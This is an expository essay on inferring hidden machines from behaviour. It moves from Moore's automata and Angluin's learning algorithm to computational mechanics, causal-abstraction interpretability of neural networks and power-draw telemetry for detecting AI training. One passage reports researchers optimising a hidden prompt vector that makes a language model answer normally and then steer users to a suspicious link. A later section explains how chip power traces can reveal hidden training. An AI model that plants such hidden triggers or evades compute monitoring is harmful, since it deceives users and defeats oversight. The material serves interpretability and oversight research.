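An observer who has ruled out a lookup table still has to find out which compact machine is in the box. Edward Moore proved the basic theorems about this in 1956 for machines whose output depends only on their present state, as the counter's lamp does. He considered one observer who has the machine's state table but doesn't know its present state, and another who has no state table.

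### Telling states apart

Two states are distinguishable if some string of key presses makes the lamp behave differently depending on which of them the machine started in. The lamp is on in A and off in B and C, so A can be distinguished from the other two without pressing a key. B and C can be distinguished by pressing 1, which turns the lamp on if the machine was in C but leaves it off if the machine was in B.

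Sorting states in this way explains why nobody outside can tell the six-state counter from the three-state one. The lamp is on in states {0, 3} and off in {1, 2, 4, 5}, which gives two groups. Pressing 1 lights the lamp from 2 and 5 but not from 1 and 4, so the larger group splits into {1, 4} and {2, 5}. No pair splits after that, because a 1 moves both members of a pair into the same new pair and a 0 moves neither. Merging each pair leaves the three-state counter. Moore proved that this kind of merging produces a single smallest machine, apart from the names of its states.

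If two states of a machine with *n* states can be distinguished at all, *n* − 2 key presses are enough. The lamp alone sorts the states into at least two groups if any are distinguishable. Each time one more key press is allowed, either a group splits or no longer string will split any, and there can be at most *n* groups.

Even an observer with the full table may be unable to find out which state a machine was in, because every test changes the state. Moore's example, with the labels changed, has four states.

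| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Z | Y | off |
| X | W | Y | off |
| Y | Z | Z | off |
| Z | X | X | on |

Any two of these states are distinguishable. For example, pressing 0 separates W from X, but it also sends both W and Y to Z, after which no test can separate those two. Pressing 1 separates W from Y, but it sends both W and X to Y. So if the lamp is off at the start, no single run is sure to reveal the starting state. Moore compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. An observer who has several identical copies, or who can reset the machine, can try both keys. The three-state counter doesn't have this problem, because neither of its keys sends two states to the same one.

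### When the table is unknown

Moore also proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the observer knows nothing else about it. Even if someone tries every string of up to 20 key presses and the lamp is right every time, the box could still contain a counter with an extra mechanism that keeps the lamp off from the 21st press on.

A limit on the machine's size removes this possibility. Suppose the observer knows that the box has at most ten states and wants to know whether it behaves like the three-state counter. The two machines together have at most 13 states, so if their starting states are distinguishable, some sequence of 11 presses will show it. The observer can enter each of the 2,048 strings of 11 symbols, resetting the box before each string and reading the lamp after every press. If the lamp is always right, the box is equivalent to the counter.

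This quickly becomes impractical for larger machines. Moore's example was a combination lock whose lamp lights only after one particular sequence of 20 binary digits. The lock needs just 21 states, one for each number of correct digits so far. An observer may have to try about a million sequences before the lamp lights, and until then the lock behaves like a box with a broken lamp. Each further digit doubles the number of sequences.

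### Angluin's algorithm

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L\*, an efficient method for inferring a machine with help from a teacher. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describe a version in which the learner may ask the teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the lamp is on after a given string. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole table, and the teacher either accepts it or supplies a counterexample, a string for which the table is wrong.

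The learner keeps a list of access strings, which lead to different states, and a list of test strings, which tell those states apart. Both lists start with only the empty string. On the three-state counter, the method goes like this:

1. The lamp is on at the start. It stays on after 0 but goes off after 1, so 1 leads to a new state and becomes an access string.
2. The lamp is also off after 10 and 11. The learner has no evidence yet that these lead anywhere new, so it proposes a two-state machine whose lamp goes off at the first 1 and never comes on again.
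3. The teacher replies with the counterexample 111, after which the real lamp is on.
4. The learner looks for the step at which its table goes wrong. The table treats 1 and 11 as leading to the same state, but one more 1 lights the lamp only after 11. So 11 becomes an access string and 1 becomes a test string.
5. The learner fills in the table below, proposes the machine it describes, and the teacher accepts.

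| Keys pressed | Lamp now | Lamp after one more 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | on | off | A |
| 1 | off | off | B |
| 11 | off | on | C |
| 0 | on | off | A |
| 10 | off | off | B |
| 110 | off | on | C |
| 111 | on | off | A |

The top three rows are the states, and the others give the remaining moves. For example, 111 behaves like the empty string, so a 1 takes C to A. The learner has asked about eleven different strings and proposed two tables. According to the lecture notes, the learner needs at most *m* equivalence queries for a machine whose smallest equivalent has *m* states. With two keys, it needs at most 3*m*² membership queries to fill in the tables, which is 27 here, plus a few to analyse each counterexample. If the box held the six-state counter, the learner would end up with the same three states.

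The learner needs both kinds of query. With only membership queries, it may never find the sequence that opens a combination lock. Angluin (1990) proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that no method using only equivalence queries can identify every finite automaton in polynomial time.

An observer can press a real box's keys and read its lamp, but has no teacher to check a proposed table. If the observer knows a limit on the machine's size, they can do without the teacher by running many more tests. Testing random strings instead takes less work. If a table is wrong about 1% of the strings the observer draws from, the chance that 500 random strings all miss the error is about 0.7%. But if a lock opens on only one sequence in a million, a table that omits the opening would almost certainly pass the same test.

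### Watching only the lamp

Now suppose the observer can't touch the keys, and someone inside presses 1 every second. The lamp repeats the pattern on, off, off. If nothing outside drives the lamp, the box must have at least three states, because with only two it could not keep the lamp off after the first "off" and turn it on after the second. An observer who has only a chip's power trace is in a similar position.

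The observer learns nothing about the 0 key. Each of the three entries for 0 in the counter's table could hold any of three states, so 27 tables fit the signal. The observer can't tell whether the box has keys, since a clock that cycles through three states would produce the same lights.

Computational mechanics, a theory that James Crutchfield and others developed from the late 1980s, defines the most that anyone can infer from such a signal. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, group past observations by what they predict. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if every possible future has the same probability after either of them:

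P(future | past 1) = P(future | past 2).

The lamp has three causal states: pasts that end in "on", pasts that end in "on, off", and pasts that end in "off, off". The theory calls the causal states and the probabilities of moving between them an ε-machine. Its statistical complexity is the average number of bits needed to say which causal state it is in. The lamp's three states are equally common, so its statistical complexity is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

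An observer who starts watching while the lamp is off doesn't yet know which causal state applies, and needs one more reading to find out. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes a machine's temporary states during such a period as reflecting the computational effort of synchronising with it.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no other way of grouping pasts predicts better than the causal states, and that none that predicts equally well has a lower statistical complexity. A group that mixed pasts from two causal states would blend two different forecasts into a less certain one. A grouping that predicts equally well must therefore keep each group inside one causal state, so it can only subdivide the causal states. The lamp's pasts could be subdivided by whether the number of flashes so far is odd or even, as the six-state counter does, but this adds one bit of memory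 without improving the forecast. Any grouping that predicts equally well with the same complexity gives the same machine, except perhaps on pasts that have probability zero.

The proofs assume that the observer knows the exact probability of every sequence and that these probabilities don't change over time. With real data, the observer has to estimate them. The word "causal" also means less here than in a causal account of implementation. Shalizi and Crutchfield adopt a probabilistic version of Hume's idea that one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first. Under this definition, a film of the lamp played in a loop would have the same causal states as the lamp.

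### A signal with no two 0s in a row

Most signals are partly random. A standard example is the golden mean process, which *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* defines as producing 0 and 1 with equal probability, except that every 0 is followed by a 1. The name comes from the number of possible strings without consecutive 0s, which is 2, 3, 5 and 8 for lengths one to four and grows with each added symbol by a factor approaching the golden ratio.

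Only the last symbol affects what can come next, so the process has two causal states. After a 1, the next symbol can be either 0 or 1, but after a 0 it is fixed.

| State | Emits 0 | Emits 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Probability 1/2, becomes forced | Probability 1/2, stays free |
| Forced | Never | Always, becomes free |

Let *p* be the fraction of the time that the process is free. It becomes or stays free in half of the cases when it was free and in all the cases when it was forced, so *p* = *p*/2 + (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 2/3. The process is forced the other third of the time. Its statistical complexity is

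−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

The entropy rate measures how unpredictable the next symbol is to someone who knows the whole past. This uncertainty is one bit in the free state, as for a coin toss, and zero in the forced state, so the average is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0, or about 0.667 bits per symbol.

The past and future share less information than the statistical complexity. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) gives the shared amount as log₂ 3 − 4/3, or about 0.252 bits. Suppose someone tries to infer the state at a given moment from only the symbols that come after it. If the first symbol is 0, the state was free. If it is 1, which happens two-thirds of the time, free and forced are equally likely, and later symbols don't help because the process is in the free state after the 1 either way. On average, 0.667 of the 0.918 bits of statistical complexity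 therefore stay unknown. *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (2009) calls such processes cryptic. For the same reason, Shalizi and Crutchfield warn against treating the information visible in a signal as the amount of memory behind it.

### How the signal can mislead about the device

A fair coin has only one causal state, because every past gives the same forecast. Its statistical complexity is zero and its entropy rate is one bit per toss. A pseudorandom generator can look just like a fair coin, although it is a deterministic program that turns a short random seed into a long stream of bits.

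A small generator's output can be easy to predict. For example, suppose a generator starts with 1000 and makes each new bit the XOR of the bits three and four places back. Its output is 100010011010111, repeated forever. To an observer who uses only the last three bits, the signal looks almost random, since after every three bits except 000 the next bit is 0 as often as 1. But an observer who uses the last four bits can predict every bit that follows. The signal has 15 causal states and an entropy rate of zero.

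A good pseudorandom generator might hold 256 bits of internal state and scramble them so thoroughly that no feasible calculation can predict its next output bit. In principle, an observer with unlimited data and computing power could still find its causal states. A real observer would estimate a statistical complexity of zero, though the true value could be as high as 256 bits, and an entropy rate of one bit, though the true rate is zero. Encrypted computation hides its workings in much the same way.

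The inferred machine can also be larger than the device. Suppose the person inside the box tosses a fair coin every second to choose between 0 and 1, and the observer sees only the lamp. When the lamp has just gone off, the counter must be in B, so the lamp can't come on next. After two readings of "off", the counter is equally likely to be in B or C, and the chance of "on" is 1/4. After three it is 1/3, and after *k* it is (*k* − 1)/(2*k*). The chance is different for every *k*, so the three-state counter's signal has infinitely many causal states. Its statistical complexity is about 2.7 bits. This is consistent with the theorem about the smallest predictor because the theorem compares only machines whose state the observer can work out from past readings.

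*The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) makes the stronger claim that the architecture of a complex system lies in its causal states. This is reasonable if "system" means the process that generates the measurements. But in the last example, the inferred machine describes the counter and the coin together, as seen through one lamp. An observer who took that machine to be what is inside the box would be wrong about both the counter and the coin.

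### Recovering a language model's hidden state

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) ask in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* whether a user can recover a language model's internal state from the text it produces. Such a model takes in a window of recent tokens (words or parts of words) and produces the next token. The new token joins the end of the window, and the oldest drops out.

Once a model with a window of *c* tokens has produced *c* tokens, the window contains only those tokens, so anyone who has read the output knows everything in the window. The activations, the numbers that the model computes from the window, depend only on the window and the model's fixed weights, so a reader who also has the weights can calculate them. Liu and colleagues conclude that a basic language model has no hidden state in this sense.

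This no longer holds if the provider adds a system prompt, text that the user can't see. Liu and colleagues tried 100 hidden prompts, each one token long, on two older models and let each model produce up to 100 tokens. The largest group of prompts that gave identical output contained about 35% of the prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B, although the activations differed within each group. When they replaced the hidden tokens with vectors that matched no word, the figures were about 70% and 15%.

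Choosing the input well helps a great deal. Liu and colleagues optimised a user prompt to distinguish between 1,000 possible hidden tokens on GPT-2, which reduced the largest indistinguishable group to about 1%. However, that prompt was a vector, so nobody could type it into a chat window. It remained open whether a better prompt could separate every case.

They also built something close to Moore's combination lock. They optimised a hidden vector that made LLaMA-2-7B answer a question exactly as it did with a harmless prompt, up to a chosen point, and then direct the reader to a suspicious link. Before that point, a user could not have told the two prompts apart. Finding such vectors took less than ten minutes on ordinary graphics cards.

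These results address the easier of Moore's two problems, finding the unknown state of a known machine. Recovering the window doesn't tell a user which model produced the text, and without the weights they can't calculate the activations.

### What behaviour implies about the inside

Behaviour sets some limits on what can be inside a box. Suppose a deterministic box with the counter's keys and lamp gives the right answer for every possible string. We can then group its physical states by what the lamp would do after each further string. This gives exactly three groups, and the keys move the box between them as the counter's table requires. On Chalmers's definition for automata without components, the box therefore implements the three-state counter, whatever it is made of.

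This holds for the brass wheel, for two memory cells and for a tape that records every key press. An observer can't tell from behaviour alone which of them is in the box, or whether separate parts hold separate bits. To learn more, the observer must either assume something about the inside, such as a limit on its size, or measure something besides the answers, such as how long they take.

For example, the keys might send radio signals to a counter in another building, which then sends an instruction to the lamp. If the lamp responds to each key within a microsecond, no signal has had time to travel more than 150 metres and back. But the distant counter could still do the counting if it sent the lamp instructions for both keys before anyone pressed one.

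## Testing a computation by intervening inside the system

An observer who can open the counter's box can see whether it contains a wheel or a tape. In a more complicated machine, even complete access may not be enough to identify the computation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understood, to see whether they could recover what the engineers knew.

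### Disabling transistors one at a time

The chip was the MOS 6502, a version of which ran the Atari games console. Hobbyists had removed its casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* starting up, with nobody playing.

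Neuroscientists often study a brain region by looking at what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the same with transistors, forcing each one permanently on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Result of forcing a transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

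(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

None of the 186 transistors is specific to *Donkey Kong*, although someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some were. The chip's transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, and a game fails if it happens to need a damaged circuit while starting up. Jonas and Kording therefore doubt that the results would carry over to other games.

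Recording the chip's activity did not help much more. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, although the chip's design shows they had no direct connection with it. The average activity of whole regions had rhythms like those of a brain, but these were only a by-product of the computing. Another method tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity. It correctly detected that the registers, which are small internal memories, affect the accumulator, where results collect, but during *Pitfall* it missed the effect in the other direction. When Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

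None of this amounts to the account an engineering student learns, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers from the registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders made of gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording partly blame the games, which use many circuits at once. Damaging a transistor would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They also say they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them.

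A search of that kind starts from a hypothesis. Suppose someone suspects that a certain wire in a decimal adder carries the 1 from the units column to the tens column. They can run the adder on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and record the wire's value. Then they can run it on 11 + 22, which doesn't, and set the wire to the recorded value. If the answer changes from 33 to 43, the wire carries the 1. This is much better evidence than a game that fails to start, because the hypothesis predicted a particular wrong answer.

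### Three gates in a small network

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base a definition of implementation on tests like this. They describe both the system and the computation as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that gives its value from the values of other variables. In the simplest kind of intervention, someone replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. The computation is a causal abstraction of the system if there is a map τ from the system's states to the computation's states, and a map ω from interventions on one to interventions on the other, such that for every permitted intervention *i*

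τ(Run(system with *i*)) = Run(computation with ω(*i*)).

We get the same result if we intervene on the system, let it run and then translate the outcome as we do if we translate the intervention first and then run the computation. In the most direct version, called constructive abstraction, each variable of the computation has its own group of variables in the system, much as each component of a combinatorial-state automaton has its own physical region. Some of the system's variables may belong to no group.

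One example is a circuit of three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. Gate B₁ compares inputs A₁ and A₂, gate B₂ compares A₃ and A₄, and gate C compares B₁ with B₂. Psychologists give children and animals a similar task. They show two pairs of objects and ask whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The circuit is one hypothesis about how someone might do this task.

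The system is a neural network with four inputs, X₁ to X₄, two rows of four hidden units, and an output Y. Each unit after the inputs takes a weighted sum of the previous row and replaces a negative result with 0. If [*z*]₊ means *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise, the first row is

- H₁ = [X₁ − X₂]₊ and H₂ = [X₂ − X₁]₊
- H₃ = [X₃ − X₄]₊ and H₄ = [X₄ − X₃]₊

When the inputs are 0s and 1s, H₁ + H₂ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. Call this sum *d*₁, and let *d*₂ be H₃ + H₄. The second row computes [*d*₁ − *d*₂]₊, [*d*₂ − *d*₁]₊, *d*₁ and *d*₂, and the output is

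Y = [|*d*₁ − *d*₂| − 0.99(*d*₁ + *d*₂)]₊.

Y is 0.01 if exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise. Under the mapping to the circuit, B₁ is 1 when H₁ = H₂, B₂ is 1 when H₃ = H₄, and C is 1 when Y is 0. The second row does not correspond to anything in the circuit.

To test this mapping, we can run the network on two inputs and move the values of H₁ and H₂ from one run to the other.

| Run | H₁, H₂ | H₃, H₄ | Y | C |
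|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1110 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Input 0100 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Input 1110, with H₁ and H₂ from 0100 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the circuit, the same swap gives B₁ the value 0 from the input 0100 and leaves B₂ at 0. B₁ and B₂ are then equal, so C should be 1, and it is. Neither run gave 1 without the swap, so the swap cannot have just copied an answer from one run to the other. If we move only H₁, C stays at 0 because H₁ is 0 in both runs, so H₁ alone is not B₁. With inputs of 0 and 1, each pair of units has only three possible patterns, so nine combinations cover every possible swap.

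Researchers call these swaps interchange interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

This kind of access can also rule out a rival circuit that behaves identically. For inputs of 0 and 1, C is 1 exactly when the number of 1s is even. A circuit that compares A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄, then compares the results, computes the same function, so no choice of inputs could tell the two circuits apart. But the inputs 0000 and 1100 both leave all eight hidden units at 0, even though A₁ equals A₃ only in the first. The hidden units therefore don't preserve whether A₁ equals A₃, which the rival circuit has to compute, so the network isn't running that circuit.

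Geiger and colleagues point out that their definition relates two mathematical objects. Applying it to a brain or a chip first requires a causal model of that brain or chip.

### Redescribing the system before the test

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own unit. For example, one unit might hold *b*₁ + *b*₂ and another *b*₁ − *b*₂. Half the sum of the two units is *b*₁, so an observer can treat that half-sum as a variable, swap its value between runs and convert the result back into values for the two units.

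When researchers trained a network on the matching-pairs task, no groups of hidden units corresponded to B₁ and B₂, according to Geiger and colleagues. A correspondence appeared once the researchers rotated the space of a layer's activations, so that each new variable was a weighted sum of the old ones. Geiger and colleagues therefore let the observer redescribe the system before grouping its variables. This redescription, which they call a translation, must be one-to-one so that no information is lost, but they leave open how complicated it may be.

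They also describe another machine for the same task, with two internal variables. D₁ compares A₁ with A₂, but nothing uses the result. D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output C copies D₂. This machine does not look like a circuit of three XNOR gates, but a translation can still define B₁ as D₁ and set B₂ to 1 when D₁ equals D₂. On every ordinary run, B₂ then correctly indicates whether A₃ equals A₄.

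The swaps succeed too. On the input 1110, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0. If we give B₁ the value 0 from another run and keep B₂ at 0, then D₁ becomes 0 and D₂ must become 1, because B₂ = 0 means D₁ and D₂ differ. The output changes to 1, as the circuit predicts, but only because the translation rewrites D₂, which held the finished answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions does not show where in a system each variable is represented.

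### Any algorithm for the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if translations may be as complicated as the observer likes, any network can be matched to any algorithm for the task it performs. The theorem covers all swaps of values that the network reaches on some input, including swaps made on top of earlier swaps. It has five assumptions:

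1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some state of the layer leads to that output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Because of the last assumption, the theorem does not match a chess program to a word processor. Like Putnam's argument about systems with inputs and outputs, it removes the distinction between different methods of computing the same function. But its mapping also correctly gives the effects of interventions, while Putnam's covered only one run.

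The proof goes through the network layer by layer. It replaces a layer's activations with new variables, each of which identifies the layer's entire state by itself. This is possible because the network reaches only countably many states, while there are uncountably many real numbers to label them with. Any one of the new variables therefore contains whatever the algorithm needs to know. (The parts in Chalmers's false implementation of a combinatorial-state automaton, which kept copies of one another's records, worked in much the same way.)

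Swapping the value of one of these variables between runs usually creates a combination that no ordinary run produces. The translation must map that combination to some state of the real units, and so far nothing determines which. In the proof, it is mapped to an unused state that leads to the output the algorithm would give. There are uncountably many such states, so one is always available. The translation therefore already contains the correct answer to every swap, much as the labels on the waterfall contained the chess moves.

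The theorem does not apply to the small network with three gates because its hidden units lose information. Language models are probably not exempt for this reason. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, almost surely satisfies the second assumption when its weights are random, ignoring the rounding of numbers in a real computer.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

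A translation can exist even if no one can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained translations on some swaps and tested them on others. They compared leaving the units as they were, rotating them, and passing them through a reversible neural network, which can learn complicated non-linear translations.

The first experiment used the matching-pairs task and a network with three hidden layers of 16 units. With rotations, the match to the circuit's comparisons was much worse in the third layer than in the first two. With the most powerful translations, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, which removed the difference that might have seemed to show where the network makes the comparisons. Even a network with random weights scored over 80%.

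The exception was an algorithm that starts by storing a copy of the first object. It scored about 50% with every kind of translation, although the theorem implies that a perfect translation exists if its assumptions hold. When Sutter and colleagues trained the translation on only 1,000 examples, it matched over 99% of them. They think the translation was too small to learn the general pattern.

The more striking results came from Pythia, a family of open language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

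Sutter and colleagues tried models of four sizes. Only the two larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but non-linear translations let the researchers match the algorithm to all four. The match was perfect for untrained models of every size with random weights. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

An untrained model has no method for choosing between Juana and Kristi, but its activations still contain the words of the sentence. The translation was trained on a million swaps, so it could learn which activations make the model output each name. The accuracy was therefore evidence about the model and the translation together, and it seems to have come from the translation.

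### Several explanations of one network

Ambiguity can also arise without complicated translations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They tested two algorithms on it by swapping the values of groups of units. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and each did so in more than one place.

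They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from parts of the network and looking for algorithms. Many parts computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each part they examined could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in several ways.

A network can have more than one such part. If it contains two working copies of an XOR circuit, either copy can compute XOR without the other. Some alternative readings may also be harmless because they differ only in how the states are labelled. A unit that is 0 only when both its inputs are 0 computes OR, but it computes AND if 0 and 1 are swapped throughout, as with the two-level gate. But Méloux and colleagues also found different algorithms that passed the same causal test, and relabelling may not account for all of them.

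They suggest that researchers who only want to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that lets them do so. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs needs a stricter test, or several tests that an explanation must pass together.

### Allowing only linear translations

The most common restriction is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. These have little room to store answers. A rotation of 16 units has only 120 adjustable numbers, while the experiment on matching pairs used 1.28 million training swaps. Linear translations should also suit neural networks, because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the previous one and can therefore easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. Neuroscientists often assume the same when they compare brain recordings with models.

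Results from Pythia give this restriction some support. As the largest Pythia model was trained, the accuracy of linear translations rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model represents the information linearly, but that they cannot justify this formally. Linear translations sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so the translations may have learned some of the task too.

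A linear test can also miss a variable that a network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite research in which language models represented the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Researchers who allow only linear translations may overlook what the network does, but if they allow non-linear ones, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

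Linear translations can also be misleading. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, and add one neuron to it. Its activation is negative when the subject is masculine and positive when it is feminine, but the neuron has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

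Suppose the extra neuron is at −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and the direction for number is at −1 for both, since both are singular. An observer defines a new variable along the diagonal between the two, and copies its value from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man. This raises both quantities by 3, so the value for number goes from −1 to +2 and the model writes "are" instead of "is". The test therefore suggests that the model uses the subject's gender to choose a plural verb, which it never does.

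In this example, the observer could discover the mistake by checking the neuron's connections. Real models also have directions that separate masculine from feminine subjects, but it is less obvious whether they are idle. *Parasite Features* reports finding such spurious variables with linear translations in two tasks, grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers. It concludes that agreement under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

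### Simplicity and new cases

An observer can look for the simplest translation that works instead of setting a limit. On the largest Pythia model, a non-linear translation with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training, so its score could not distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. Translations with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later in training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The minimum complexity of a successful translation therefore seems to be informative about the model, even when the best score is not.

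Like Millhouse's ranking of interpretations by length, this can show that one mapping is better than another, but not that the better one is good enough. Geiger and colleagues think simplicity matters because simple algorithms are more likely to predict what a system will do next. They cite evidence that neural networks and people tend to learn compact solutions, which would make a simple hypothesis more likely to be right.

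Sutter and colleagues also tested prediction directly. Their main experiments on Pythia used new test sentences, but the names in them had already been used to fit the translation. They repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with new names. On the model with random weights, they could no longer find a match, even with complicated translations. On the trained model, the non-linear translation still scored perfectly and the linear one reasonably well.

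This is the best evidence in these experiments that the trained model contains something the random one lacks. Like the translation for the random model, a decoding of Putnam's rock fits the states it was made for but doesn't help with the next one. Geiger and colleagues describe a similar success with linear translations on a model that determines whether a price lies between two others. Knowing where the model stores the relevant variables helped predict whether it would still answer correctly when the price was in an unfamiliar currency.

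Testing on new sentences might not reveal that the gender neuron is idle. The neuron responds to gender in those sentences too, so the diagonal variable could still pass the test. An observer needs to check separately whether the model uses the information when nobody is intervening.

Geiger and colleagues leave all of these restrictions out of their definition of implementation. They are inclined to accept every translation, because each one gives an observer reliable control over the system in the terms of the algorithm. They treat simplicity and success on new cases as marks of a good explanation. On this view, a network that satisfies the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task, but most of those algorithms explain little about it.

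That may suit a scientist who chooses explanations for a purpose. It doesn't much help a functionalist who thinks a mind depends on the algorithm as well as the behaviour, because two networks with the same behaviour could then implement all the same algorithms. Such a functionalist needs the definition itself to include a restriction that doesn't depend on what anyone wants to predict.

### Starting from single neurons

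A network's individual neurons are an obvious candidate for a natural set of variables, because an observer can use them without translation. Two publications from late 2026 challenge the belief that most neurons mix unrelated concepts, which had led many researchers to give up on them. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

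If these findings hold for other models, observers have more reason to start with neurons and to ask for evidence before accepting a more complicated translation. Training fixes the neurons before anyone proposes an algorithm, so an observer cannot adjust them to fit it.

A single variable of an algorithm may correspond to several neurons together. In the small XNOR network, H₁ and H₂ each have a clear function, but only the two together make up B₁. A language model might spread one variable over hundreds of neurons that are each easy to interpret. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on matching pairs, using the units without any translation generally gave the lowest scores.

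A neuron can also have a clear meaning but no effect. The idle gender neuron would be easy to interpret, and the transistors that tracked the screen's brightness seemed to have a clear job. Observers still have to intervene on a neuron to find out whether the rest of the network uses it.

Each neuron of a language model is a number that the chip recalculates for every token and stores in whatever memory is free, not a physical part of the chip. To run intervention tests on the hardware itself, an observer would first need to know how voltages map to neurons and where the software had stored each number at that moment.

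## Telling from power draw whether a chip is running an AI model

An observer can measure a chip's power draw by clamping a probe around its power cable, without knowing where the software stores anything. With the probe alone, the observer can't control the inputs or see the outputs or any single memory cell, much like someone listening to clicks from the brass counter's box. A chip draws more current when more of its transistors are switching, and less when its arithmetic units are waiting for data. Its power draw is therefore a side channel, a physical by-product of computing that carries information about the work.

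### Why training and inference draw power differently

A typical layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs *x* by a table of weights *W*. This is the forward pass, and it is all that inference needs. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how changing each weight would affect the model's error. For every layer, the chip starts from *g*, which records how much each of the layer's outputs affects the error. It multiplies *g* by *W* to find the effect of each input, and *g* by *x* to find the effect of each weight. The backward pass therefore needs two large multiplications per layer and the forward pass needs one, so training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this as a physical constraint on anyone who trains a model.

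Each training step ends with an update, in which the chip slightly changes the weights. The update takes little arithmetic, but the chip has to move all the weights in and out of memory, so its arithmetic units are mostly idle.

Inference has a fast and a slow phase too. The H200, an NVIDIA chip for data centres, can do about 989 trillion operations a second and fetch 4.8 trillion bytes a second from memory. Suppose it runs a model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each, and each token needs about two operations per weight. Reading a prompt of 1,000 tokens then takes about 16 milliseconds of arithmetic, while fetching the weights takes about 3 milliseconds. Generating one new token takes only 0.016 milliseconds of arithmetic, but fetching the weights still takes about 3 milliseconds. With a single user, the chip's arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time during generation.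 Serving many users together reduces this idle time, because the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them.

For *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded chip power ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs, which train an existing model further, and 405 inference runs. Their description of the phases fits this account, and the entry for the update comes from measurements on an H200.

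| Phase | Main work | Power draw |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass in training | One multiplication per layer | Short and high |
| Backward pass | Two multiplications per layer | Longer and more variable |
| Update | A little arithmetic on each weight | A brief, quiet dip |
| Prompt reading | A forward pass on many tokens at once | Short and high |
| Token generation | A forward pass for one token per user | Longer and lower |

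Training software also pauses from time to time to save a copy of the model, and power then falls to a low plateau.

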